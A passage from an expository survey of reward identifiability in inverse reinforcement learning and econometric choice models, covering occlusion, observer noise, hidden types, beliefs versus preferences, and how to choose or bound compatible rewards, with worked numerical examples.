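Taking second derivatives, averaging and reversing the sign gives

information in Y = information in (Y, Z) − average information Z would add once we know Y.

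With several weights, each term is a matrix. If the two terms on the right are equal for some direction of change in the weights, the visible data contain no information about that direction, even if complete data would contain some.

If she goes left at the fork with probability p, seeing which road she takes provides p(1 − p) units of information about her log odds, or about 0.20 when p is 73 per cent. The gap hides all of this information when both roads take four minutes, but none of it when they take three and five minutes.

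Hidden data can also remove only some of the information about a reward. Suppose a traffic light adds two minutes to the left road on half of all trips, and she still goes left 73 per cent of the time. A five-minute gap could now come from either road. Her log odds are still identifiable, but the information in each observed gap falls to 0.04, so we need almost five times as many trips to estimate them with the same precision.

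Because Fisher information concerns only small changes, it can be positive when two quite different sets of weights fit. Suppose the hidden area contains two forks in a row, and the left-hand road has a view both times. Staying on one side takes four minutes and switching sides takes six, so the gap shows whether she switched but not which side she was on. If switching costs her 1 and each view is worth v, she stays on one side with probability

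(eᵛ + e⁻ᵛ)/(eᵛ + e⁻ᵛ + 2e⁻¹).

This is 81 per cent whether v is 1 or −1, so we can't tell whether she likes the view or dislikes it.

### Learning from robots and people out of view

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes occlusion and sensor noise as common problems in robotics. For example, a robot learning from a human worker may lose sight of the worker when a colleague walks past the camera.

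The simplest approach is to use only the visible steps. Bogert and Doshi's *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion with State Transition Estimation* (2015) matched an agent's features only over the states that the observer could see. This is sound if whether we see a step depends only on the agent's state, because a soft-optimal agent's choice also depends only on that state. The model's predictions must also leave out the hidden states, or the agent will seem to avoid them. But ignoring the gaps discards their length and end points, which are the only data we have at our fork.

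In *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, Bogert, Lin and colleagues instead fill in the gaps in the trajectories. Their method alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current reward weights to calculate how likely each completion of a gap is, then averages the features over the completions using these probabilities. The maximisation step finds weights that reproduce these averages, treating them as observed. The method can settle on a local optimum, so the observer runs it from several random starting points and keeps the solution with the highest entropy.

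At the fork where both roads take four minutes, this method would return whatever pothole weight it started with. If we start at w_J = 1, the expectation step fills in the left road on 12 per cent of trips, and the maximisation step finds that a weight of 1 fits this exactly. If we ran the method from several starting weights and kept the solution with the highest entropy, we would get the starting weight closest to zero, but this wouldn't be evidence that the driver is indifferent to potholes.

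*A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018) presents a version that updates the weights as each new trajectory arrives. In the simulation, a robot watches two guards patrol a hallway and must then reach a goal without either guard seeing it. It has to infer the guards' weights on six features, only two of which matter to them. The robot's view covers 30 per cent, 70 per cent or all of the patrol.

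Even with a full view, the robot succeeded in only about 65 per cent of runs with the new version, and it never succeeded in more than 40 per cent with the original. The original ran out of time in over half the runs when visibility was low and in 10 per cent when it was full, so the success rates partly reflect computing speed. With enough data, both versions learned about equally well.

Arora and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the learned weights are likely to fit the visible behaviour almost as well as the true weights do, but they need not be close to the true weights. For example, when both roads take four minutes, every pothole weight fits the data equally well.

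Long gaps in a trajectory have too many possible completions to list. Mai, Low and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, avoid listing them by solving linear equations for the probability of getting from the last state before a gap to the first state after it. The number of systems of equations to solve doesn't grow with the number of gaps. On taxi trips through a network of thousands of road links, this method worked better than ignoring the gaps or using expectation-maximisation. Expectation-maximisation could do worse than ignoring the gaps when it considered too few completions.

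Mai and colleagues calculate the probability of ever reaching the far end of the gap, so it doesn't depend on how long the gap lasts. Our driver always reaches the exit, so we would learn nothing at the fork from their method, even if one road takes three minutes and the other takes five. If the record has timestamps, we can calculate the probability of emerging after exactly k steps by multiplying k one-step transition matrices, allowing only hidden states in between.

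### Noisy observers

Robots also misread what they see. Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, sum over the true states and actions behind each noisy reading as well as over the gaps. They also add a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights chosen before seeing the data, and look for the weights that maximise

log P(Y | w) + log P(w).

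One simulation compared marginal MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimation with a version of expectation-maximisation that used the same noise model. In the simulation, a drone watches a fugitive cross a 4-by-4 grid where forest hides some of the squares. The drone sometimes records the wrong position for a fugitive who has reached the goal. With 10 to 40 per cent of steps hidden, the policies learned by marginal MAP lost less value than those learned by expectation-maximisation.

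In the other test, a robot arm learned to sort onions from 12 recordings of a person, with an average of four hidden states in each. The vision system misread about 30 per cent of what it saw. Marginal MAP was more than ten times as fast as expectation-maximisation on this task. The arm then sorted 50 artificial onions with each learned policy:

| Outcome | Marginal MAP | Expectation-maximisation |
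|---|---|---|
| Blemished onion in the bin | 23 | 16 |
| Good onion in the bin | 2 | 10 |
| Good onion left on the conveyor | 18 | 15 |
| Blemished onion left on the conveyor | 7 | 9 |

The arm sorted 41 onions correctly with marginal MAP and 31 with expectation-maximisation. It sorted one batch with each method, and the batches contained different numbers of blemished onions. The test also doesn't show how close either method came to the person's true weights.

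Suresh and Doshi assume that the observer knows how often it makes mistakes. Suppose a camera at our fork records the wrong road 30 per cent of the time. If the driver goes left on 73 per cent of trips, the camera records "left" on 59 per cent. We can recover the 73 per cent if we know the error rate and it is not exactly 50 per cent. But if we assume an error rate of 20 per cent, we will infer that she goes left on 65 per cent of trips and estimate her log odds of going left as 0.64 instead of 1.

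Indirect observations can sometimes provide more evidence about the hidden steps. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2021) gives the example of a reflection in a robot's chrome plating that shows an object hidden from direct view. The paper's model can learn to use such reflections. It also estimates which sensor readings come from the agent and which from other objects. On a simulated 5-by-5 grid with up to 13 distracting objects, the model did nearly as well as a method that knew the true trajectories, provided it had a reasonable initial guess about the source of each reading.

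### What a prior adds

When the visible data contain no information about a parameter, its estimate comes from the prior. Suppose we give the driver's two weights independent normal priors with the same variance. If both roads take four minutes, our estimate of w_J stays at the prior mean and our uncertainty about it doesn't fall, however many trips we observe.

When the roads take three and five minutes, the data establish only that w_T − w_J = 0.5. As the data accumulate, the estimate approaches the point on that line closest to the prior means. If both means are 0, that point is w_T = 0.25 and w_J = −0.25, and the negative w_J implies that the driver likes potholes. If both means are 1, it is w_T = 1.25 and w_J = 0.75.

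A prior can express real knowledge, such as that nobody enjoys potholes. We can check which conclusions depend on it by refitting the model with a different prior. In this example, the difference between the weights would stay the same but their sum would change.

### Hidden types of people

In economics, the hidden variable is often a lasting difference between people. Economists usually assume that the population consists of a few types, each with its own reward weights. They then average the probability of each person's choices over the types, weighting each type by its share of the population. To recover the types, we need to see each person make several choices.

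Suppose there are two types of driver, each with its own fixed probability of taking the main road, and that a driver's choices on different days are independent once we know her type. The two probabilities and the share of each type make three unknowns. Watching each driver for one day gives us one number, the share of drivers on the main road. Watching for two days adds the share who take it both times, and a third day adds the share who take it all three times. Two days are not enough to distinguish these populations:

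| Population | Main road on one day | On both of two days | On all three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half take it 80% of the time, half 20% | 50% | 34% | 26.0% |
| 36% take it 90% of the time, 64% take it 27.5% | 50% | 34% | 27.6% |

By the same count, three types would require five days and four types would require seven. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009) showed that three periods can be enough for more than two types if recorded conditions, such as travel times, vary and the types respond differently enough to them. "Differently enough" means that if we list each type's choice probabilities under all the conditions, no list is a weighted sum of the others. Bunting (2023), in *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models*, notes that economists usually assume this requirement holds without deriving it from the model, and quotes Kasahara and Shimotsu's warning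 that data cannot test it.

Hu and Shum showed in 2012 how to identify a model with a hidden variable that changes over time, provided that its next value depends only on the present situation. Their result requires four periods of data if the process stays the same over time and five if it doesn't. Bunting notes that their conditions require the hidden variable to affect how the recorded state changes, so the result doesn't cover permanent types of agent that differ only in their choices.

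Even under these conditions, the numbering of the types is arbitrary. If we swap the weights and shares of types 1 and 2, every probability stays the same. The numbering doesn't affect predictions about the whole population, but if we average the weights of "type 1" over several runs of an algorithm, we may be averaging different types. Sorting the types by one of their weights usually prevents this.

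Recovering the types gives us a policy for each one. Whether we can then recover each type's reward weights depends on the same rank conditions as for a single agent.

Bunting's result allows tastes to vary continuously and separately for each option. It requires four periods of data if the agent's problem never ends, but two can be enough, under further conditions, if we observe the agent's final decision. He assumes Gumbel shocks, a known discount factor, a payoff of zero for one action and recorded variables that vary continuously. In the four-period result, the recorded state can't include the previous choice, which rules out habits.

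If we assume finitely many types, the data also identify the number of types under Bunting's conditions. Without such conditions, the data generally give only a lower bound on that number.

Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2018), in *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models*, recover some weights without assuming anything about how types are distributed. Suppose a driver gets an extra reward h for taking the main road if she also took it the day before. Compare the histories (ring, main, ring, main) and (ring, ring, main, main). Both begin and end the same way and include the main road twice, so her personal taste for it cancels. Only the second includes the main road on consecutive days, which makes it eʰ times as likely as the first for every driver. If h is 1, the second history appears about 2.7 times as often, whatever the mix of drivers.

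This works even if she looks ahead. Today's choice is the only part of tomorrow's state that she controls, so future rewards add the same amount to the appeal of the main road whichever road she took yesterday. If her reward also depends on how long she has kept to one road, that amount can change with yesterday's choice. Aguirregabiria and colleagues find that some effects of duration are then identifiable for people who ignore the future but not for people who look ahead. Their method also doesn't recover the distribution of tastes, which most predictions about changed conditions require.

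Estimating a model with many types can be slow because it requires solving a planning problem repeatedly for each type. In *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) speed this up by stopping the inner calculations early. They prove that stopping early doesn't change the final estimate when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the calculation is set up in either of two standard ways.

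The largest model fitted to data on household cola purchases had ten types and took about 4.8 minutes to estimate. A one-type model understated households' response to a cola's price by up to about 85 per cent, and the compensation they would need for a soda tax by up to about 90 per cent.

### Proxies for a hidden variable

We may be able to learn about a hidden variable from a proxy, a recorded variable related to it. In the earlier treatment example, we couldn't tell from the records whether the doctors were choosing erratically or responding to patients' blood pressure. Suppose the records also include dizziness, which the doctors ignore when choosing a treatment. Suppose too that it affects 80 per cent of patients with low blood pressure and 20 per cent of the others. If the doctors give A to every patient with low blood pressure and B to everyone else, 80 per cent of the patients on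 A and 20 per cent of those on B will be dizzy. If the doctors choose erratically, 35 per cent of each group will be dizzy.

We can convert the share of dizzy patients in any group into the share with low blood pressure by inverting the matrix of probabilities linking the two. If dizziness were equally common in patients with and without low blood pressure, the matrix would have no inverse and the proxy would be useless. A hidden variable with five possible values would require a proxy with at least five possible values.

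*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses proxies when a hidden variable affects the expert's actions, their results and the reward. Under similar invertibility conditions, its method calculates the expected reward of a policy that depends only on the recorded state. But the method uses data that include the reward at every step, which is unavailable in inverse reinforcement learning.

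In 2023, Ruan and colleagues studied a related problem in which rewards are not recorded. They used a diagram of which variables affect which to give conditions under which an imitator can perform as well as an expert who responds to hidden variables, even without knowing the expert's weights.

### Dislike of rain or expectation of rain

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows its own state. If it sees only part of the state, we can easily mistake its beliefs about the rest for preferences. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, warns that a reward learned without some of the relevant states can reflect a traveller's beliefs and constraints as well as her preferences. For example, someone who seems to prefer staying at home may have children to look after or no transport she can use.

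Suppose a woman carries an umbrella on 73 per cent of mornings. Carrying it costs her 1, getting wet costs her d, and she believes that the chance of rain is b. At a temperature of 1, her log odds of taking the umbrella are b·d − 1, so we can infer that b·d = 2. She may dislike rain intensely but rarely expect it, or dislike it mildly and expect it most days:

| Believed chance of rain | Cost of getting wet | Takes umbrella now | If carrying it costs 0.5 | If she knows it will rain |
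|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 73% | 82% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 4 | 73% | 82% | 95% |
| 80% | 2.5 | 73% | 82% | 82% |

A lighter umbrella doesn't change her beliefs, so all three explanations predict the same response to it. They make different predictions about what she will do if she learns that it will certainly rain.

The problem grows quickly with the number of states. With 1,000 states and five actions, an agent's beliefs about transitions have almost five million free parameters, while its policy gives only 4,000 equations. Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which we can estimate from data. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption.

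If we know the reward, we can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues of how professional tennis players choose where to serve. If a server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, we can infer from her choices how she thinks each direction affects her chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues also had to restrict the form of these beliefs. In the umbrella example, if we knew that getting wet had a reward of −4, we could infer that the woman puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent.

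### Using data on beliefs

Knowing the woman's beliefs on different days would reveal her penalties for getting wet and for carrying the umbrella. Suppose she takes the umbrella on 73 per cent of mornings when she thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent, and on 45 per cent of mornings when she thinks it is 20 per cent. Her log odds of taking it are 1 and −0.2. The difference of 1.2 comes from a 30-point change in her belief, so the penalty for getting wet is 1.2 / 0.3 = 4, and the penalty for carrying the umbrella is then 1.

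We might learn her beliefs by asking her each morning, if her answers are honest and she acts on them. Using a published forecast instead is risky because she may not trust it. If she thinks rain is only half as likely as forecast, the same choices imply that getting wet lowers her reward by 8. Varying the forecast wouldn't expose the mistake, because the data determine only the product of her trust in the forecast and her dislike of getting wet.

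We can also calculate an agent's beliefs if we know what it saw and how it interprets evidence. Suppose it rains on 20 per cent of days, and the morning sky is dark on 80 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of dry ones. If the woman knows this and applies Bayes' rule, she puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent under a dark sky and about 6 per cent under a clear one. With penalties of 4 for getting wet and 1 for carrying the umbrella, she takes it on 73 per cent of dark mornings and 32 per cent of clear ones. An observer who recorded the sky could use these two frequencies to recover both penalties.

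In 2011, Choi and Kim extended inverse reinforcement learning to agents that cannot fully observe the state. Their methods replace the state with the agent's belief about which state it is in. The agent averages the features over the possible states according to how likely it thinks each one is, and the observer looks for reward weights that explain the agent's choices.

If nobody recorded the sky, we have to sum over what she might have seen. She takes the umbrella on 45 per cent of days overall, which gives only one equation for two costs. But if we know whether it rained later in the day, we can use the weather as a proxy for the sky. She takes the umbrella on 65 per cent of rainy days and 40 per cent of dry ones. From these figures we can work out that she takes it 73 per cent of the time when the sky is dark and 32 per cent when it isn't, and then infer her costs. We must know how reliable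 a dark sky is as a sign of rain, and assume that she knows it too.

An agent may also choose how much information to gather. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) considers agents that optimise both their actions and their observations. Someone who hates getting wet might check the forecast more carefully, so her beliefs would depend on the reward we are trying to infer.

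## What can be concluded when the weights are not fully determined

A rank condition either holds or fails, but weights can be almost impossible to recover in practice even when it holds. At her usual fork, the driver gives us the equation 10w_T − 4w_J = 1. Suppose she also passes another fork, where one road saves 10.05 minutes, three seconds more than at the usual one, and again has four extra potholes. With weights of 0.3 and 0.5, her log odds of taking that road are 1.015, so

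10w_T − 4w_J = 1,

10.05w_T − 4w_J = 1.015.

The only solution is the true pair of weights. But if our estimate of 1.015 is 1 per cent too high, the solution becomes about (0.5, 1). If it is 1 per cent too low, we get about (0.1, 0), which describes a driver who doesn't mind potholes. We would have to watch her at the new fork on about 50,000 mornings to bring the standard error down even to 1 per cent.

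### Rank conditions that nearly fail

The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. In this example, changing the weights by a vector of length one changes the pair of log odds by as much as 15.3 or as little as 0.013, depending on the direction. These are the two singular values, and their ratio, about 1,200, is the condition number. A high condition number means that small errors in the data can cause large errors in the weights. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so it treats 0.013 and 15.3 the same.

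If we had instead watched the driver during the roadworks, when her log odds were −4w_J, the condition number would have been 3. A 1 per cent error in the new log odds would have given weights of 0.302 and 0.505.

Errors in this matrix, like those in the recovery matrix, almost always raise the rank and so hide a failure. If the two forks were identical, the true rank would be one, but mistiming a road by three seconds would raise the calculated rank to two.

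When we compare two environments, the smallest singular value is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't affect behaviour. Cao and colleagues therefore judge stability by the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest.

Rolland and colleagues give a test that allows for errors in the transition probabilities. Suppose each estimated transition matrix differs from the true one by at most ε, measured by the largest singular value of the difference. Let σ be the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix [D₁ D₂]. The true matrix then satisfies the rank condition if

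σ > ε√(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂).

The right-hand side is the most that the errors could have added to any singular value. With 18 states and five actions, their bound on ε at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.36 with 10,000 samples and 0.035 with a million. At a discount factor of 0.9, σ would have to exceed about 1 with the smaller sample and 0.1 with the larger to pass the test. The condition is only sufficient, so the reward may still be identifiable if the test fails. The estimate may also be imprecise when the test passes, because if σ is 0.1, an error in the log probabilities can become ten times as large in the value functions.

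### Reporting every compatible reward

If many rewards fit the data, we can report all of them. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much data this takes for an exactly optimal agent with a fixed number of steps. They call the set of compatible rewards the feasible set. If the reward may vary from step to step, each member has the form

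r_t(s, a) = V_t(s) − E[V_{t+1}(s′)] − c_t(s, a),

where c_t(s, a) is zero for actions the agent takes and zero or positive for the others. In other words, a compatible reward is a shaping term minus a penalty for actions the agent avoids.

Their algorithm samples every combination of state, action and step equally often. With H steps, it needs on the order of

H³|S||A|(|S| + log(1/δ))/ε²

samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every reward in the true set is then within ε of one in the estimated set, and vice versa. Metelli and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

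Restricting the form of the reward shrinks the set of rewards consistent with the observed behaviour, but it can also make that set sensitive to small estimation errors. Suppose a driver always takes the left lane into town, which leads to a covered car park on 51 per cent of mornings and to an open one on the rest. The right lane leads to each half the time. If her reward depends only on where she parks, she must like the covered car park at least as much as the open one. But if we estimate the 51 per cent as 49, we will conclude that she likes the open one at least as much as the covered one.

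Metelli and colleagues use examples of this kind to show that arbitrarily small errors in the transition probabilities can move a restricted set of rewards by a fixed distance. This can happen if we require the reward to depend only on the state, to stay the same at every step, or to favour the agent's choices by a minimum margin. It doesn't happen to the unrestricted set. They add that the problem may lie in estimating the set through the transition probabilities, so other methods may still be able to learn state-only rewards.

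With many states, finding the whole set of possible weights can be impractical even for a reward with a single weight. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, consider an agent that chooses once between two actions. In every state, the first action gives a reward of w, which is between −1 and 1, and the second gives zero. If the agent takes the first action in every state, w could be anything from 0 to 1. If it takes the second action in just one state, w must be zero. We would have to observe the agent in every state to rule out the second case.

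Lazzati and colleagues grade reward functions instead of only accepting or rejecting them. They measure how far the agent's expected total reward falls below the best possible total under a proposed reward function. Suppose someone chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. If the proposed rewards are 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup, the shortfall is 0.01. If the muffin's reward were 0, the shortfall would be 1. The feasible set excludes both reward functions because neither makes the muffin the best choice, but the first comes closer to explaining the behaviour.

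In the one-weight example with a million equally likely states, a single exception gives w = 1 a shortfall of only a millionth, so we don't need to find every exception. The algorithm takes a proposed reward and decides whether it is compatible enough. If the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, the number of environment samples the algorithm needs depends on d but not on the number of states.

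A small shortfall alone does not make a reward plausible, since a constant reward always has a shortfall of zero. Dividing a reward by 100 also divides its shortfall by 100, so a reward of 0.01 for the cake and nothing for the muffin scores as well as one that values the two almost equally. Comparing shortfalls is therefore meaningful only if we fix the scale of the rewards.

### Choosing one reward by an added principle

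Most algorithms return a single reward, so they need a way to choose among the rewards that fit the data. The table applies four principles for making this choice to the driver's equation, 10w_T − 4w_J = 1. All four reproduce her present choices, but they give different predictions of how often she will take the main road when roadworks make both roads equally slow.

| Principle | w_T | w_J | Main road during roadworks |
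|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squares | 0.086 | −0.034 | 53% |
| One nonzero weight, on time | 0.1 | 0 | 50% |
| One nonzero weight, on potholes | 0 | −0.25 | 73% |
| Closest to (1, 1) | 0.57 | 1.17 | 1% |

If we choose the weights that use the fewest features, time and potholes tie. A common way to favour sparse weights is to minimise the sum of their absolute values, which here selects time. But if we measured time in hours, the weight on time would be 6 instead of 0.1, and the same rule would select potholes. Changing the units would therefore lead us to conclude that the driver enjoys potholes.

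Maximum-margin methods choose the reward under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. If the driver took the main road every morning and we fixed the length of the weight vector at one, these methods would give weights of 0.93 and −0.37. The weight on potholes is negative only because the road she chose has more of them. Maximum-entropy methods find the most random behaviour that matches the observed averages of the features. They don't resolve the ambiguity here, because every pair of weights that satisfies the equation produces the same behaviour.

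Shehab, Tercan and Ozay's *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* studies rewards that may change at every step before a deadline. One of its principles is to choose the reward that changes least often. The algorithm works backwards from the deadline, finds the longest period that a single reward can explain, and then starts a new period.

Starting from the deadline gives the fewest possible changes, because the values assigned to states at the end of a period don't affect whether one reward can explain it. Adding a single shaping term to the reward throughout the period compensates exactly for any change in those values. The algorithm therefore never needs to end a period early to make the preceding one easier to explain.

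Shehab and colleagues tested this on a 5-by-5 grid over 50 steps, with rewards that changed five times. The agreement score in the table is 1 if the estimated periods match the true ones perfectly and averages 0 for random guesses.

| Trajectories | Changes found, on average | Agreement with true periods |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
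| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

With fewer trajectories, the algorithm allows for more error in the estimated policy, so a simpler history of the agent's preferences fits. Someone who saw only the result from 200,000 trajectories might think they had been almost constant.

Their other principle is to use as few features as possible when the features are unknown. They put the reward for each step in a column of a matrix, whose rank is the number of features required. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the singular values instead. This can reveal which rewards the features can express, but not the individual features. If the features "home" and "water" fit the data, their sum and difference also fit, with different weights. Shehab and colleagues therefore had to align the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them.

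They also tested predictions in two altered grids, one with a wall and one with squares that the agent often failed to leave. The scores are log-likelihoods, so higher is better:

| Basis of prediction | Grid with wall | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Fewest features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Weights that drift randomly | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| One unchanging reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
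| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

Choosing the reward with the fewest features worked well, but the true reward had only two features. In the grid with the wall, the other two ways of choosing a reward gave worse predictions than assuming the agent would keep its old policy. The true weights had in fact drifted randomly, so even a correct assumption about how they changed was not enough for an accurate prediction.

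### Questions with the same answer for every compatible reward

Some predictions are the same for every compatible reward. If a new road saves the driver 5 minutes and has 2 more potholes, her log odds of taking it are 5w_T − 2w_J, which is half of 10w_T − 4w_J. Every pair of weights that fits her earlier choices therefore gives a 62 per cent chance that she takes it.

Rolland and colleagues extend this idea to whole environments. Suppose we have observed soft-optimal agents with the same reward in two environments, and D₃ is the shaping matrix of a third. Every reward that fits both agents gives the correct policy in the new environment if and only if

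rank [D₁ D₂] = rank [D₁ D₂ 0; D₁ 0 D₃] − |S|.

Any change in the reward that we could not detect in the first two environments is therefore also undetectable in the third, so we would learn nothing new about the reward by observing another agent there.

The firm with varying productivity satisfies this condition, although its reward was not identifiable. When Rolland and colleagues raised the volatility of productivity from 0.02 and 0.04 to 0.6, every compatible reward still gave the correct investment policy. In the windy grid, observing four experts was also enough to predict behaviour under new wind distributions.

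Rolland and colleagues also show that watching agents with two discount factors in one environment is enough to predict behaviour at any other discount factor, provided that at least one action can be taken before or after any other without changing the probabilities of where the agent ends up. The grid doesn't quite meet this requirement because of its edges, but the predictions still worked there. They also give an example where the requirement isn't met and the predictions are wrong.

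Even a single environment is enough to compare policies within it, because shaping adds the same amount to every policy's total reward. For example, under both the flat and the toll reward, an agent that starts in A gets a total of −6.93 whether it always stays or always moves. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* therefore uses the log-policy reward to calculate the difference in expected total reward between two policies. This calculation is valid as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same.

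When compatible rewards give different answers, we can choose the answer with the smallest worst-case error. Suppose we know that the driver's weight on potholes is between 0 and 1, so her weight on time is between 0.1 and 0.5. The midpoint, 0.3, can be wrong by at most 0.2, whereas an arbitrary value from the range could be wrong by as much as 0.4.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses demonstrations and stated preferences to estimate how much someone prefers one policy to another. The algorithm finds the smallest and largest differences that any compatible reward allows, then reports the midpoint. The largest possible error is half the width of that range, and we can use it to decide whether we need more data.

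In one example, a simulated person called Alice values three kinds of object along a road. After six demonstrations and comparisons, the difference in value between two policies could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Because this range includes zero, the data don't establish which policy Alice prefers. The midpoint is 0.2, and the true difference was 0.39. The midpoint could have been wrong by as much as 0.82, and an estimate from an arbitrary compatible reward by as much as 1.64. The midpoint minimizes the largest possible error, but it need not be the most likely value.

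If we want to estimate the reward itself, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error may lie outside the set of rewards compatible with the observed trajectories, in which case choosing it means reporting a reward that we know is wrong.

### When the exact weights matter

Researchers disagree about whether to try to identify a reward exactly. Cao and colleagues argue that we often need the exact reward because nothing less lets us predict behaviour in a changed environment. Rolland and colleagues show that exact identification can be unnecessary if we know the new environment, as with the firm. Lazzati and Metelli add that further data may not be available, and that the assumptions needed to identify the reward may be too strong.

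The case for exact identification is much stronger when we don't know which changes to the environment we will need to consider. The rank condition for prediction applies to one new environment at a time, so rewards that give the same predictions in one new environment may give different predictions in another.

We can imitate someone without knowing her real preferences, but Skalse and Abate stress that we need them to understand her motives. Without knowing whether the driver minds potholes, we can predict that she will take the new road 62 per cent of the time. But to tell the council whether filling the potholes would make her better off, we need to know her weight on them, which her present choices don't reveal.

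### When the agent model is wrong

All these methods rely on a model of how rewards produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate derive conditions on how far an agent can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes misleading. They find that the models are robust to some departures but very sensitive to others.

Apart from shaping, assuming the wrong temperature only rescales the inferred reward, so the same policy is still optimal. A small error in the discount factor can have much worse consequences.

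Suppose an agent in the two-state world chooses each action half the time. Its discount factor is 0.9, but we assume 0.89. For any function v, we would then accept the reward

log 0.5 + v(s) − 0.89E[v(s′)].

If v is 0 in A and 10 in B, an agent with this reward and the true discount factor would end each step in B 52 per cent of the time, close to the observed 50 per cent. If v in B is 1,000 instead, the figure is 99.995 per cent. With the wrong discount factor, both rewards fit the observed policy perfectly. Because the reward is ambiguous in this way, a small error in the discount factor can lead to a very large error in the predicted behaviour.

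More realistic models can reduce the problem. Skalse and Abate point out that the standard models assume people discount the future exponentially and are risk-neutral, while behavioural research suggests otherwise. They cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward but that these errors shrank as the model improved.

According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that learning the agent model from the same data as the reward always allows degenerate solutions, even if the algorithm prefers simple explanations. For instance, someone who perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises its negative. To tell them apart, we need information about the person that actions alone can't provide.

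### Confidence intervals under a stated normalisation

If we assume a model and a normalisation, we can also measure the uncertainty from a limited sample. *Efficient Inference* provides confidence intervals for soft-optimal agents without requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of known features. It treats the discount factor as known and sets the temperature to 1.

To pick one reward from each family, we choose a reference policy ν and specify its average reward g(s) in every state. Setting one action's payoff to zero is a special case, in which ν always takes that action and g is zero. The normalised reward is then

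r(s, a) = g(s) + Q_ν(s, a) − average of Q_ν(s, a′) under ν,

where Q_ν is the long-run value of each action to an agent that afterwards follows ν and receives the reward log π(a | s) − g(s).

If we estimate the policy and transition probabilities with flexible machine-learning methods and insert the estimates into this formula, the result often has a bias that makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. The paper's estimator adds a correction that removes the main part of this bias. If the initial estimates are accurate enough and no action is too rare, the remaining error is approximately normal in large samples, so we can compute valid confidence intervals.

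These intervals depend on the normalisation. In the earlier farming example, setting the soybean payoff to zero gave a corn payoff of 2.8 after corn. If we had instead fixed the soybean payoffs at their true values of 3 and 1, we would have recovered the true corn payoff of 4. With enough data, we could get a narrow interval around 2.8 or around 4, each valid for its own normalisation.

An interval for the difference in value between two policies avoids this problem if the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. For example, we could use one to estimate how much a farmer would lose by planting only corn. The interval would still not account for error in the assumed discount factor.
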